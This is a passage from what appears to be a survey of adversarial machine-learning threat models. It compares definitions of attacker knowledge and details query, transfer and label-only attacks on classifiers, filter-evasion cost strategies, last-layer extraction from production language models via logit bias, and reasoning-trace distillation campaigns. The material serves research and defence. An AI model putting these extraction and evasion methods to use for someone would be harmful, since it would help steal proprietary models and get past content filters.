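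Optimising an attack more thoroughly on the surrogate can make it transfer less well. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that attacks built in many small steps transfer worse than single-step attacks, although guiding the steps better can reverse this. The extra steps probably exploit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The low-loss jailbreak suffixes described earlier showed a similar effect between prompts.

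Zhang and Li's claim that examples built for one model fool another "with a similar probability" is too strong as a general rule. The universal pattern built on VGG-19 worked less often on other networks, and the four attacks meant to slow down object detectors did not transfer at all.

### One attack, different labels

Authors mostly agree that a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning, as four surveys show:

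- For Zhang and Li, a grey-box attacker may know the architecture, training data and training settings, but not the parameters.
- For Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, the attacker can know all of those and the parameters too, but not the defence.
- For Zhang and colleagues, the attacker either has partial knowledge or can query the model.
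- For Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, grey-box attacks are transfer attacks.

The table applies these definitions, and those of Biggio and Roli and of Vassilev and colleagues, to two versions of a surrogate attack on an image classifier. In both, the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, parameters, training data or defences. In the first version, the attacker labels the surrogate's training images by querying the target. In the second, the attacker trains the surrogate on a public labelled dataset and sends nothing to the target until the attack.

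| Definition from | Labels from queries | Labels from a public collection |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Grey-box or black-box | Grey-box or black-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Black-box | Black-box |
| Zhang and Li | Black-box | Black-box |
| Ramirez and colleagues | Black-box | Black-box |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Black-box | Grey-box |

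The last two rows use "grey-box" and "black-box" in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues call query attacks grey-box because a query extracts information from the target, and transfer attacks black-box because the attacker learns nothing directly from it. They acknowledge that this departs from the traditional classification. Guesmi and colleagues call an attack black-box if the attacker queries the model and grey-box if the attacker relies on transfer without queries.

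Attacks of this kind can be classified in two ways under Biggio and Roli's scheme. They discuss these attacks under "zero knowledge", which has the tuple $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. But they also say that anyone attacking an image classifier knows the features, since these are the pixels. Knowing the features removes the hat from $\mathcal{X}$, and the result is the tuple for the surrogate-learner case, which they call grey-box.

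Even the meaning of "white-box" varies slightly. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in white-box knowledge when they define the three levels, and they give an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as an example of grey-box. In their later section on white-box evasion, the attacker needs to know only the architecture and parameters.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture, parameters and training data, and gives the Llama and DeepSeek language models as typical cases. The developers of those models have generally published the parameters but not the training data, so an attacker would not meet the full definition. The paper's example of a black-box target is Claude, which attackers can reach only by sending it inputs and reading the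 outputs. The paper describes security formally as games, and these leave out grey-box attackers, although its table of attacks lists prompt injection and jailbreaks as possible at all three levels of knowledge.

A claim that a model "resists grey-box attacks" could mean that it withstood an attacker who knew everything except the defence, or one who had never queried the model. Because these results are so different, stating which components the attacker knows is clearer and takes only a few more words.

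### Ranking knowledge with oracles

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, propose a more precise way to describe attacks on image classifiers. They represent each piece of knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the attacker one type of information, and group the oracles into four categories. An oracle can also track how many queries the attacker has left.

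| Category | What an oracle might provide |
|---|---|
| Model | The parameters, the exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, the scores for a chosen input, or only its label |
| Data | The training data, other data from the same distribution, or data from a different distribution |
| Training | The original training procedure, or partial information such as the loss function |
| Defence | The method and its settings, the method alone, or a list of possible methods |

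Unlike Biggio and Roli's tuple, this scheme has a separate category for the defence. It also separates knowledge of the model's parameters from access to its outputs.

One oracle dominates another if the attacker can efficiently work out everything the second provides from what the first provides. For single pieces of information, with $x$ as the input, the condition is

$$O_2 \sqsubset O_1 \quad \text{if some efficient } g \text{ satisfies } g(O_1(x)) = O_2(x) \text{ for every } x$$

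where $O_1$ is the dominant oracle. (Further rules deal with sets and lists. Under one of them, knowing the exact architecture dominates having a list of candidates that includes it.)

Scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. An attacker who receives 0.7 for class A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C knows that the label is A. To show that the reverse is false, Fenaux and Kerschbaum imagine two models that give identical scores on every input except one. On that input, the first model might return the scores above and the second 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Both models label it A, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell them apart, however many inputs they try, and no procedure can recover the scores from the labels. The difference matters to an attacker because the second model is much closer to labelling that input B.

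The proof compares attackers who can make the same number of queries, so it doesn't show whether ten queries that return scores make an attacker stronger than a million that return labels.

An attacker who has the parameters knows at least as much as one who has the scores and the architecture, because they can run the model on any input. Scores and architecture do not, in general, reveal the parameters. With enough queries, an attacker can solve for the parameters of a linear model, but for a nonlinear model, many different sets of parameters may fit any finite number of scores.

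Other types of knowledge have no ranking. A model's architecture and its answers don't determine each other, so an attacker who knows the architecture and sees labels is neither better nor worse informed than one who sees scores but doesn't know the architecture. An attacker who has both the scores and the architecture is better informed than either. The three sets of data in the table are also unranked among themselves. Fenaux and Kerschbaum order oracles only within a category, so the scheme doesn't rank training data against scores.

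This is why the usual three labels aren't points on a single scale. Many pairs of attackers fall under "grey-box" without either knowing more than the other. When one attacker does know more, ranking them guarantees only that the better-informed attacker could do at least as well, by ignoring the extra information if necessary. It doesn't show how much that information helps.

### Projected gradient descent under five assumptions

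Fenaux and Kerschbaum demonstrate the scheme on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack by Madry and colleagues. PGD alters an image in repeated small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $y$ is the true label. The attack moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the permitted range, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest permitted image.

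Madry and colleagues tested a model protected by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They described two of their attackers as white-box and three as black-box. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list what each attacker knew.

| Attacker | Original label | Model | Data | Training | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the target | White-box | Parameters | None | Loss function | None listed |
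| PGD with a different loss | White-box | Parameters | None | None | Full |
| Transfer from a separately trained copy | Black-box | Scores and architecture | Training data | Original procedure | Full |
| Transfer from a copy without the defence | Black-box | Scores and architecture | Training data | Original procedure | None |
| Transfer from another architecture | Black-box | Possible architectures | Training data | Original procedure | Full |

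All three attackers labelled "black-box" have the training data and the original procedure, so they would be grey-box by Vassilev and colleagues' definition. The white-box attackers don't need either because they can compute gradients on the target itself.

The table also shows that the scheme is hard to apply consistently. It lists no defence knowledge for ordinary PGD, but in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's worked example the same attacker is fully aware of the defence. It lists scores as knowledge for attackers who prepare their images on a copy, although they don't need the target's scores to do that. Because adversarial training is part of the training procedure, an attacker who knew the original procedure would also know the defence. These problems would be harder to notice if the attacks were described only as "black-box".

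### How much does knowledge help?

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mostly from 2022 onwards, and selected 20 for closer study. They compared the published results for error-generic attacks that make small changes to images. Some papers reported results for the same method both with access to the target's parameters and by transfer. The table gives success rates on undefended ImageNet classifiers, using the survey's abbreviations for the methods.

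| Method | With the target's parameters | By transfer |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| ATA | 100% | 79.7% |
| LGV | 97.1% | 72.4% |
| SSAH | 98.6% | 19.1% |

(For SSAH with parameters, the survey's summary prints 95.56%, but its detailed results give 98.56%, which fits the accompanying score.)

All four methods did better with the parameters, but the gap ranged from about 4 to 79 percentage points. Attackers who could only query the model did as well as those with parameters. One method that used only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, and one that used only scores succeeded 98.5%. These methods differed and measured their changes in different ways, so the results are consistent with the proof that scores dominate labels.

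Few of these figures are directly comparable. BIA's attacks could change each pixel by up to 10/256 of its range and SSAH's by up to 8/256. ATA could change 1,024 pixels completely, and LGV's limit for its transfer attacks was not stated. The target models varied too. ATA was designed for vision transformers, a newer type of network, and its 100% comes from attacks on them, while its transfer figure comes from attacks on convolutional networks, an older type. SSAH's transfer figure comes from a single model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum set it aside.

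A raw success rate also gives the attack credit for mistakes that the model would have made anyway. To correct for this, they propose a relative score:

$$\text{score} = (\text{error rate under attack})^2 - (\text{error rate on ordinary images})^2$$

LGV's transfer attack produced an error rate of 45.4% on the Inception-v3 network. But the network already misclassified 23.8% of ordinary images, so the attack scores only $0.454^2 - 0.238^2 \approx 0.15$. BIA's transfer attack produced an error rate of 85.8% on the same network and scores 0.68. Many papers omitted the error rate on ordinary images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to take it from other papers that had tested the same architecture.

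They conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had assumed, provided the attacker has the training data and procedure. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the best transfer attack on undefended models succeeded 92.6% of the time, 7.3 percentage points below the best white-box attack in the comparison. Another transfer attack, which used only data from a different distribution, succeeded 47.2% of the time. This suggests that the training data matter a great deal to an attacker who lacks the parameters, but the 47.2% figure comes from a single custom-built model.

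In the survey, the same transfer method scored about the same as white-box attacks on defended CIFAR-10 models, with an average of 0.167 compared with 0.163 and 0.160. This comparison probably overstates how well transfer works, because the attacks were tested on different defended models. Four of the five targets in the transfer test used one type of defence, and the attack succeeded against them 41% to 52% of the time. It succeeded only 21.6% of the time against the fifth, which used Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, and that model already misclassified 12.9% of ordinary images.

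In the survey's cleanest comparison, two white-box attacks targeted the same defended model. SSAH succeeded 21.3% of the time and A³ 47.0%. The attackers had nearly the same knowledge; A³ also used the training loss function, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this could explain the gap. How well an attack uses its information can matter more than a difference in the information, so a white-box test that uses a weak attack may give the model's owner false confidence.

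### Should a defender assume the attacker knows everything?

Huang and colleagues base their assumptions on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because such a system is compromised as soon as the secret gets out. Designers of encryption therefore assume that the enemy knows the algorithm, and Huang and colleagues recommend assuming the same for learning algorithms. Anyone could read the source code of SpamBayes, for instance.

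They treat the other components less strictly. A designer might keep the features secret, but many tasks use standard ones, and an attacker may be able to approximate the rest. Secrecy is more realistic for training data, which organisations often protect for other reasons. Even so, spammers know part of a spam filter's training data because they wrote it.

The principle is harder to apply here than in cryptography. A cipher has a short key that its owner keeps secret and can replace. The nearest equivalent in a learning system may be a secret random element, such as the starting point for training. Huang and colleagues warn that many starting points may lead to the same decisions, in which case the secret protects nothing, and they know of no strong security guarantee from this kind of randomness. Keeping the parameters secret helps against attacks that need them, but an attacker can often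 use a surrogate model instead.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge can be too pessimistic. An attacker who knows the algorithm, features and data can rebuild the classifier and design the best possible attack on it, but few real attackers know this much. Preparing for such an attacker also has drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive. An owner who could realistically keep the data secret may accept these drawbacks for protection they don't need.

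Huang and colleagues decide what a realistic attacker could know, then measure how much each piece of information helps. They did this with three attackers on the Abilene detector, who ranged from knowing nothing about the traffic to knowing all of it in advance. This approach seems better for deciding how much to spend on a defence. Assuming that the attacker knows everything is still safer when claiming that a defence works, because the owner usually can't tell when a secret has leaked.

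### Knowledge of the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Suppose a classifier has a detector in front of it that calculates a suspicion score $r(x')$ for each input and rejects anything above a threshold $\tau$. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector maximises the usual objective $\mathcal{A}(x')$, and the detector may catch the result. An adaptive attacker instead solves

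$$\max_{x' \in \Phi} \mathcal{A}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x') \le \tau$$

where $\Phi$ is again the set of changes the attacker can make. The attackers in federated learning who added a constraint to make their malicious updates look ordinary were doing the same thing.

In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, this attacker has full awareness of the defence. An attacker with partial awareness might know how the detector calculates $r$ but not the value of $\tau$, and would have to push the suspicion score as low as possible to be safe. An attacker who has only a list of possible detectors could try to pass all of them, which leaves fewer usable inputs.

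Adaptive and white-box attacks are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of white-box covers adaptive attacks, in which the tester explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences. However, an attacker with every parameter of the classifier may not know that a detector screens its inputs. An attacker who can see only labels may have read a published description of the detector and planned for it. "Adaptive" can also describe an attacker who chooses each query based on the previous answer, which doesn't require any knowledge of a defence.

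Ramirez and colleagues call an attack "grey-box" when the attacker knows everything but the defence. Their grey-box attacker is therefore non-adaptive but has full knowledge of the model. They say that researchers usually evaluate defences in this setting. Such tests can show that a defence stops attacks designed for an unprotected model, but not how well it works once attackers find out about it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, evaluators should assume that attackers will find out, so Vassilev and colleagues call for tests against strong adaptive attacks.

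## What the attacker can learn by querying the model

An attacker who doesn't have a model's parameters can often send it inputs and study its outputs. Under most definitions, black-box attackers include both a malware author who has one chance to get a file past a company's scanner and a customer who can send a million images to an online classifier. The customer has a much easier task, because each answer helps in choosing the next query.

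*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) classifies these attackers along four dimensions. The first is whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt. The second is the feedback, which may be only a label, confidence scores for the top *k* labels, or scores for every label. The third is how much the distribution of the attacker's own data overlaps with that of the target's training data, and the fourth is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

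A search of the main security, machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, along with the references in the papers found, produced 164 attacks on image classifiers. These attacks filled only half of the grid's 24 cells.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top-*k* scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little or none | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
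| No overlap, plenty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Partial overlap, little | Studied | Empty | Empty | Studied |
| Partial overlap, plenty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Complete overlap, little | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |
| Complete overlap, plenty | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |

Some of the empty cells describe ordinary attackers. Someone attacking a medical image classifier can download ImageNet but probably can't get the hospital's scans, so they fall in an empty row. The top-*k* column has only one entry, although commercial services commonly return scores for only a few labels. Google's Cloud Vision, for example, returns scores for a few of its tens of thousands of labels.

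An attacker who downloads a ready-made model instead of data counts as having no data, but their row in the grid depends on the data used to train that model. Some attackers in the "little" rows therefore have excellent surrogate models.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

A white-box attacker calculates the gradient from the parameters. An attacker who sees scores can estimate it by nudging one feature at a time, using a formula that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives as

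$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

$F(x)$ is the score, $h$ is a small number, and $e_i$ is a list with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a filter uses two features and blocks anything with a score above 0.5. The attacker's file has the features (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.60. With $h = 0.1$, the attacker sends four variants:

- Raising the first feature gives 0.62 and lowering it gives 0.58, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2.
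- Raising the second feature gives 0.52 and lowering it gives 0.68, so the slope is −0.16 / 0.2 = −0.8.

The attacker should lower the first feature and raise the second, which affects the score more. If the slopes stay the same, moving each by 0.15 lowers the score by 0.03 + 0.12, to 0.45, which gets the file through.

The method takes two queries for every feature, as *GenAttack* (2018) points out. A colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. *ZOO* (2017), which brought this approach to deep networks, reduced the number by updating a few coordinates at a time, searching a smaller space of changes and concentrating on the pixels that mattered most. Its success rate was comparable to that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Later methods save more queries by slightly changing many pixels at once in random directions.

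Other attackers don't use the gradient. They try a random change, keep it if the score moves the right way, and repeat. The Square Attack, one of the best methods of this kind, starts with random noise, and in Suya and colleagues' tests this noise alone fooled an Inception-v3 network on about 35% of images. A fair share of any error-generic success rate may therefore come from images that were easy to attack.

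### Searching with labels only

If the filter in the example had returned only "blocked" or "allowed", all four variants would have come back "blocked" and the attacker would have learned almost nothing. Label-only attacks therefore work at the decision boundary, where a small change does alter the label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the steps that most of them share:

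1. The attacker picks a direction that leads from the original image to one that the model puts in a different class.
2. A binary search finds the boundary along that line. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. The attacker tests slightly different directions to see whether the boundary is closer.
4. The attacker adopts a better direction and repeats the search until the altered image is close enough to the original.

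The methods differ mainly in the third step. OPT runs a complete binary search for every direction it tests. HopSkipJump uses one query per direction, which shows only which side of the boundary a point is on. This gives less information about each direction but takes far fewer queries. OPT needed a median of 9,731 queries and HopSkipJump 1,752 to reach the same size of change on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack, the first of these methods, originally took more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

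### Combining queries with a surrogate

Hybrid attacks combine queries with a surrogate model. The attacker can start a query attack from an adversarial example made on the surrogate, or use the surrogate's gradients to find promising directions to search. The attacker can also use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate.

An experiment by Suya and colleagues shows how much surrogates can distort a comparison between attacks. The ODS-RGF attack takes its search directions from surrogates, and its designers had reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They prepared each image on the surrogates, sent it to the target, and ran the Square Attack only if the image failed to fool the target.

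| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

The published advantage came from the surrogates rather than from a better way of using them. The number of queries per image may also vary widely around the average of 117. For example, the average would be about 117 if 95% of the images worked at the first attempt and the other 5% took the usual 2,317 queries.

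### When extra feedback doesn't help

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes the only top-*k* attack in the survey and also reports an error-specific attack on Google Cloud Vision. The class an error-specific attacker wants may not be among the labels the model returns, so the attack starts from an image of that class and gradually moves it towards the original image while keeping the class among the returned labels.

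Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack in the same way and tested both on a service that returns only the top label and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. Their version clearly beat the older one as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label, beat both for most of the query range.

An attacker who sees scores can do anything an attacker who sees only labels can, so the result must reflect how little work has gone into this setting. The scores should help a good deal, because at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with all the scores almost always succeeded. Current top-*k* attacks therefore don't show that returning one score is harmless.

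### Comparing attacks by running time

Transfer attackers send nothing to the target model until they are ready, so the main resource they use is computing time on their own machines. Researchers usually compare these attacks after a fixed number of optimisation steps, often 10 for error-generic attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop there. They compared error-specific attacks over 100 steps and then over 30 minutes per batch of five images.

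After 100 steps, a method called SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of another called MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast per step, and it did better when both ran for the same time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate against one network rose from below 20% after 40 steps to nearly 80% with enough steps.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because the attacker has no reliable local signal. The altered images fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, long before success against the target levelled off, so an attacker who stopped at that point would do much worse than necessary. But against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving on the surrogates.

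Running time also matters for query attacks. BayesOpt, a label-only attack that fits a statistical model to past answers before choosing each query, succeeded more often than RayS when few queries were allowed, but RayS did much better given the same running time. An attacker who wants to limit queries to avoid detection might prefer BayesOpt. RayS would suit someone who has the model on their own hardware inside a secure enclave, which hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries.

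### Queries that raise an alarm

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. On a social network, uploading a holiday photograph costs next to nothing, while uploading an image that the filter flags as pornographic may cost the attacker their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose measuring

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

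where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries. The model assigned 953 of them to the class the attacker was trying to escape, and a filter would have flagged those. In every label-only attack measured, at least half the queries were of this kind. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs a dollar in replacement accounts, the HopSkipJump attack costs $1.75 for the queries and $953 for the flags.

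Binary search causes some of the flagged queries, since about half its queries land on the wrong side of the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to breaking as few eggs as possible while finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. The attacker can instead start on the safe side and approach the forbidden image in small steps. With a thousand steps, this takes up to a thousand harmless queries but only one flagged query, whereas binary search takes ten queries, about five of which are flagged.

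Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the attack. A stealthy version of RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many harmless ones. It also worked on a commercial image filter. A stealthy HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless ones, which makes sense only if a flagged query is roughly a thousand times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that earlier attacks in effect counted both kinds of query equally, while the stealthy attacks counted only flagged ones, and it develops attacks for the cases in between. That seems more realistic, because a real attacker has reason to limit both.

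### Copying the model

With enough queries, a black-box attacker can move towards white-box knowledge of the model. An attacker who extracts a copy of the model may aim for accuracy or fidelity. An accurate copy does the same job about as well as the target, but may make different mistakes. A copy with perfect fidelity gives the same output as the target on every input.

Suya and colleagues point out that a surrogate for transfer attacks only has to share the target's weaknesses, which is probably easier than matching all its predictions. Even so, DisGUIDE, a method for attackers with no data of their own, uses at least 4 million queries to copy a classifier of the small CIFAR-10 images. The attacker only has to make these queries once and can then reuse the copy.

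Copying a model exactly can be intractable. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) constructs networks for which the number of queries needed to make a faithful copy grows exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even given both sets of parameters. These are worst-case results, and they assume that the attacker learns only from queries. Other researchers have copied a network by measuring the power consumption of the chip that ran it.

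Trained networks are often easier to copy than worst-case networks. Most exact attacks target networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, and an attacker can work out the parameters of individual units from the places where the pieces meet. For years these attacks needed the exact scores. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that needs only labels. The attack recovered a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core.

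*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) soon introduced a faster method. "Polynomial time" means that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found an exception. Some units are almost always active, and a single one can halt the attack until the attacker finds an input that switches it off. Finding such an input becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (August 2026) reported removing a different bottleneck, with a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. Its tests used fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier, so exact copying from labels is still far from working on the models that companies sell.

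### One layer of a production language model

These methods are hard to use on language models because the input is words, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount, and because the models are vastly larger and contain many components besides ReLU units. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to recover the last layer alone.

After reading a prompt $p$, the model has an internal state $g(p)$, a list of $h$ numbers. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to produce one raw score, or logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

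$$z = W\, g(p)$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the internal state, whose size is $h$. If $h$ were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each prompt would yield a list of five logits, but every list after the second would be a weighted sum of the first two. An attacker can therefore find $h$ by collecting lists until new ones are all weighted sums of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model used as a test, this method gave the correct value, 2,048. It gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, which officially has 768 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues found that the model effectively uses only 757.

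The attacker can use the same lists to recover the last layer's matrix $W$ up to an unknown factor, obtaining $W G$, where $G$ is some $h \times h$ matrix. No query can determine $G$, because a model with the last layer $W G$ and internal states $G^{-1} g(p)$ would give identical answers.

Commercial interfaces didn't return complete lists of logits. Some did return the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and they let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ pushes it into the top five. If $R$ is the token that was originally likeliest, and $y_R$ and $y_i$ are the log probabilities that now come back, then

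$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

If the bias is 20 and the log probabilities are −8 for $R$ and about 0 for $i$, the original logits differ by 12. Each query covers four tokens this way, with the fifth place reserved for $R$.

Researchers recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and that of babbage for $12, which also revealed that the models' internal states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the size of the internal state, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

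OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other defences, forbidding requests that use both the bias and the log probabilities, because the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log probabilities would not have been enough, because an attacker can still adjust the biases until the model's chosen token changes, which takes 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Removing the bias would stop every version of the attack they describe, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as keeping output to a fixed format.

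The recovered layer reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, but it does not give the attacker white-box knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the nonlinear layers beneath it.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

By 2026, AI companies were much more worried about attackers who copy a model's capabilities without recovering its parameters. These attackers use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies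 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

Anthropic's figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be very strict to make a difference. The individual requests don't look unusual either. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because the evidence builds up only over many requests.

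The most valuable output is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which several companies hide. Some interfaces returned this reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and customers sent it back with their next request so that the provider didn't have to store it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reported that these encrypted blocks worked across sessions, users and models. The researchers could pass a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same provider, and the weaker model would write out the reasoning in plain text. This worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google until the companies fixed the flaw.

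OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign, begun in early July, to extract hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, it involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. The weakness was in the interface, which allowed what one conversation had produced to be read in another without anyone breaking the encryption.

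In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the measures. Older models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. Filters check for attempts to extract reasoning, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. This charge directly raises $c_{\text{flagged}}$, but it also falls on some innocent customers, because a false-positive rate just under 0.1% would block nearly 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

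The reduction applies to reasoning taken from Anthropic's own platform, so it doesn't show how many distillers moved to another provider. For this reason, the agencies recommend that companies share information about campaigns. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would make the copied model worse, but a wrongly suspected customer could also get worse answers without knowing why.

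### What the interface designer controls

A provider can't decide how clever its attackers are, but it does decide what they see.

| Decision | What it gives an attacker | Limit or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return scores as well as labels | Gradient estimates | Hiding scores still leaves boundary searches |
| Offer log probabilities and a token bias | Cheap recovery of the last layer | Removing them breaks legitimate uses |
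| Set rate limits | Fewer queries per account | Attackers spread queries over thousands of accounts |
| Return encrypted reasoning | Nothing, if it works only where it should | Tighter controls can break customers' software |
| Allow fine-tuning | A way to change the model without seeing its parameters | The provider can screen the training examples |
| Publish the weights | Full knowledge of the parameters | The provider can't withdraw them |

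Fine-tuning access is hard to place on a scale of attacker knowledge. The customer uploads examples, and the provider adjusts a copy of the model on its own servers. The customer can change the copy's behaviour considerably without knowing any of its parameters. However, Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker who recovers the last layer before and after fine-tuning could work out how the provider's fine-tuning service operates.

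Publishing a model's weights makes most of the other decisions irrelevant for that model. The attacker can compute exact gradients on their own hardware, without rate limits or flagged queries. Publication also affects companies that keep their models closed, because anyone attacking those models can use the published one as a surrogate.

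## What the attacker can change, and at what cost

An attacker may know every parameter of a model and still be able to change very little. A spammer who has a filter's source code can rewrite the body of a message but can't change its arrival time or the lines that mail servers add on the way. A capability is what the attacker can change, which might be some training messages, the pixels of an image or the text of one web page, and a constraint is how far the attacker can change it. Together they determine $\Phi$, the set of altered versions the attacker can produce.

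### A few points changed freely, or every point changed slightly

Huang and colleagues use two models of what an attacker can do to data. In the insertion model, the attacker can add only a small number of data points but has full control over their content. Spam fits this model because a spammer can write any message but can get only a limited number into the training set. The natural measure of such an attack is the number of messages it needs.

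In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only by a limited amount. The attack on the Abilene network's traffic detector fits this model. Each data point records the traffic in one time interval, most of which comes from other people, so the attacker cannot create a data point from scratch. The size of the change is measured by the total traffic added.

The features also limit what the attacker can do. SpamBayes has a practically unlimited number of features, but the attacker can only decide whether each word is present or absent. No single word can therefore do much damage, but one long message can affect thousands of words at once, which is how the dictionary attack works. The Abilene detector has only 54 features, and each can take any value up to the capacity of the link, so an attacker does better by changing a few of them a lot.

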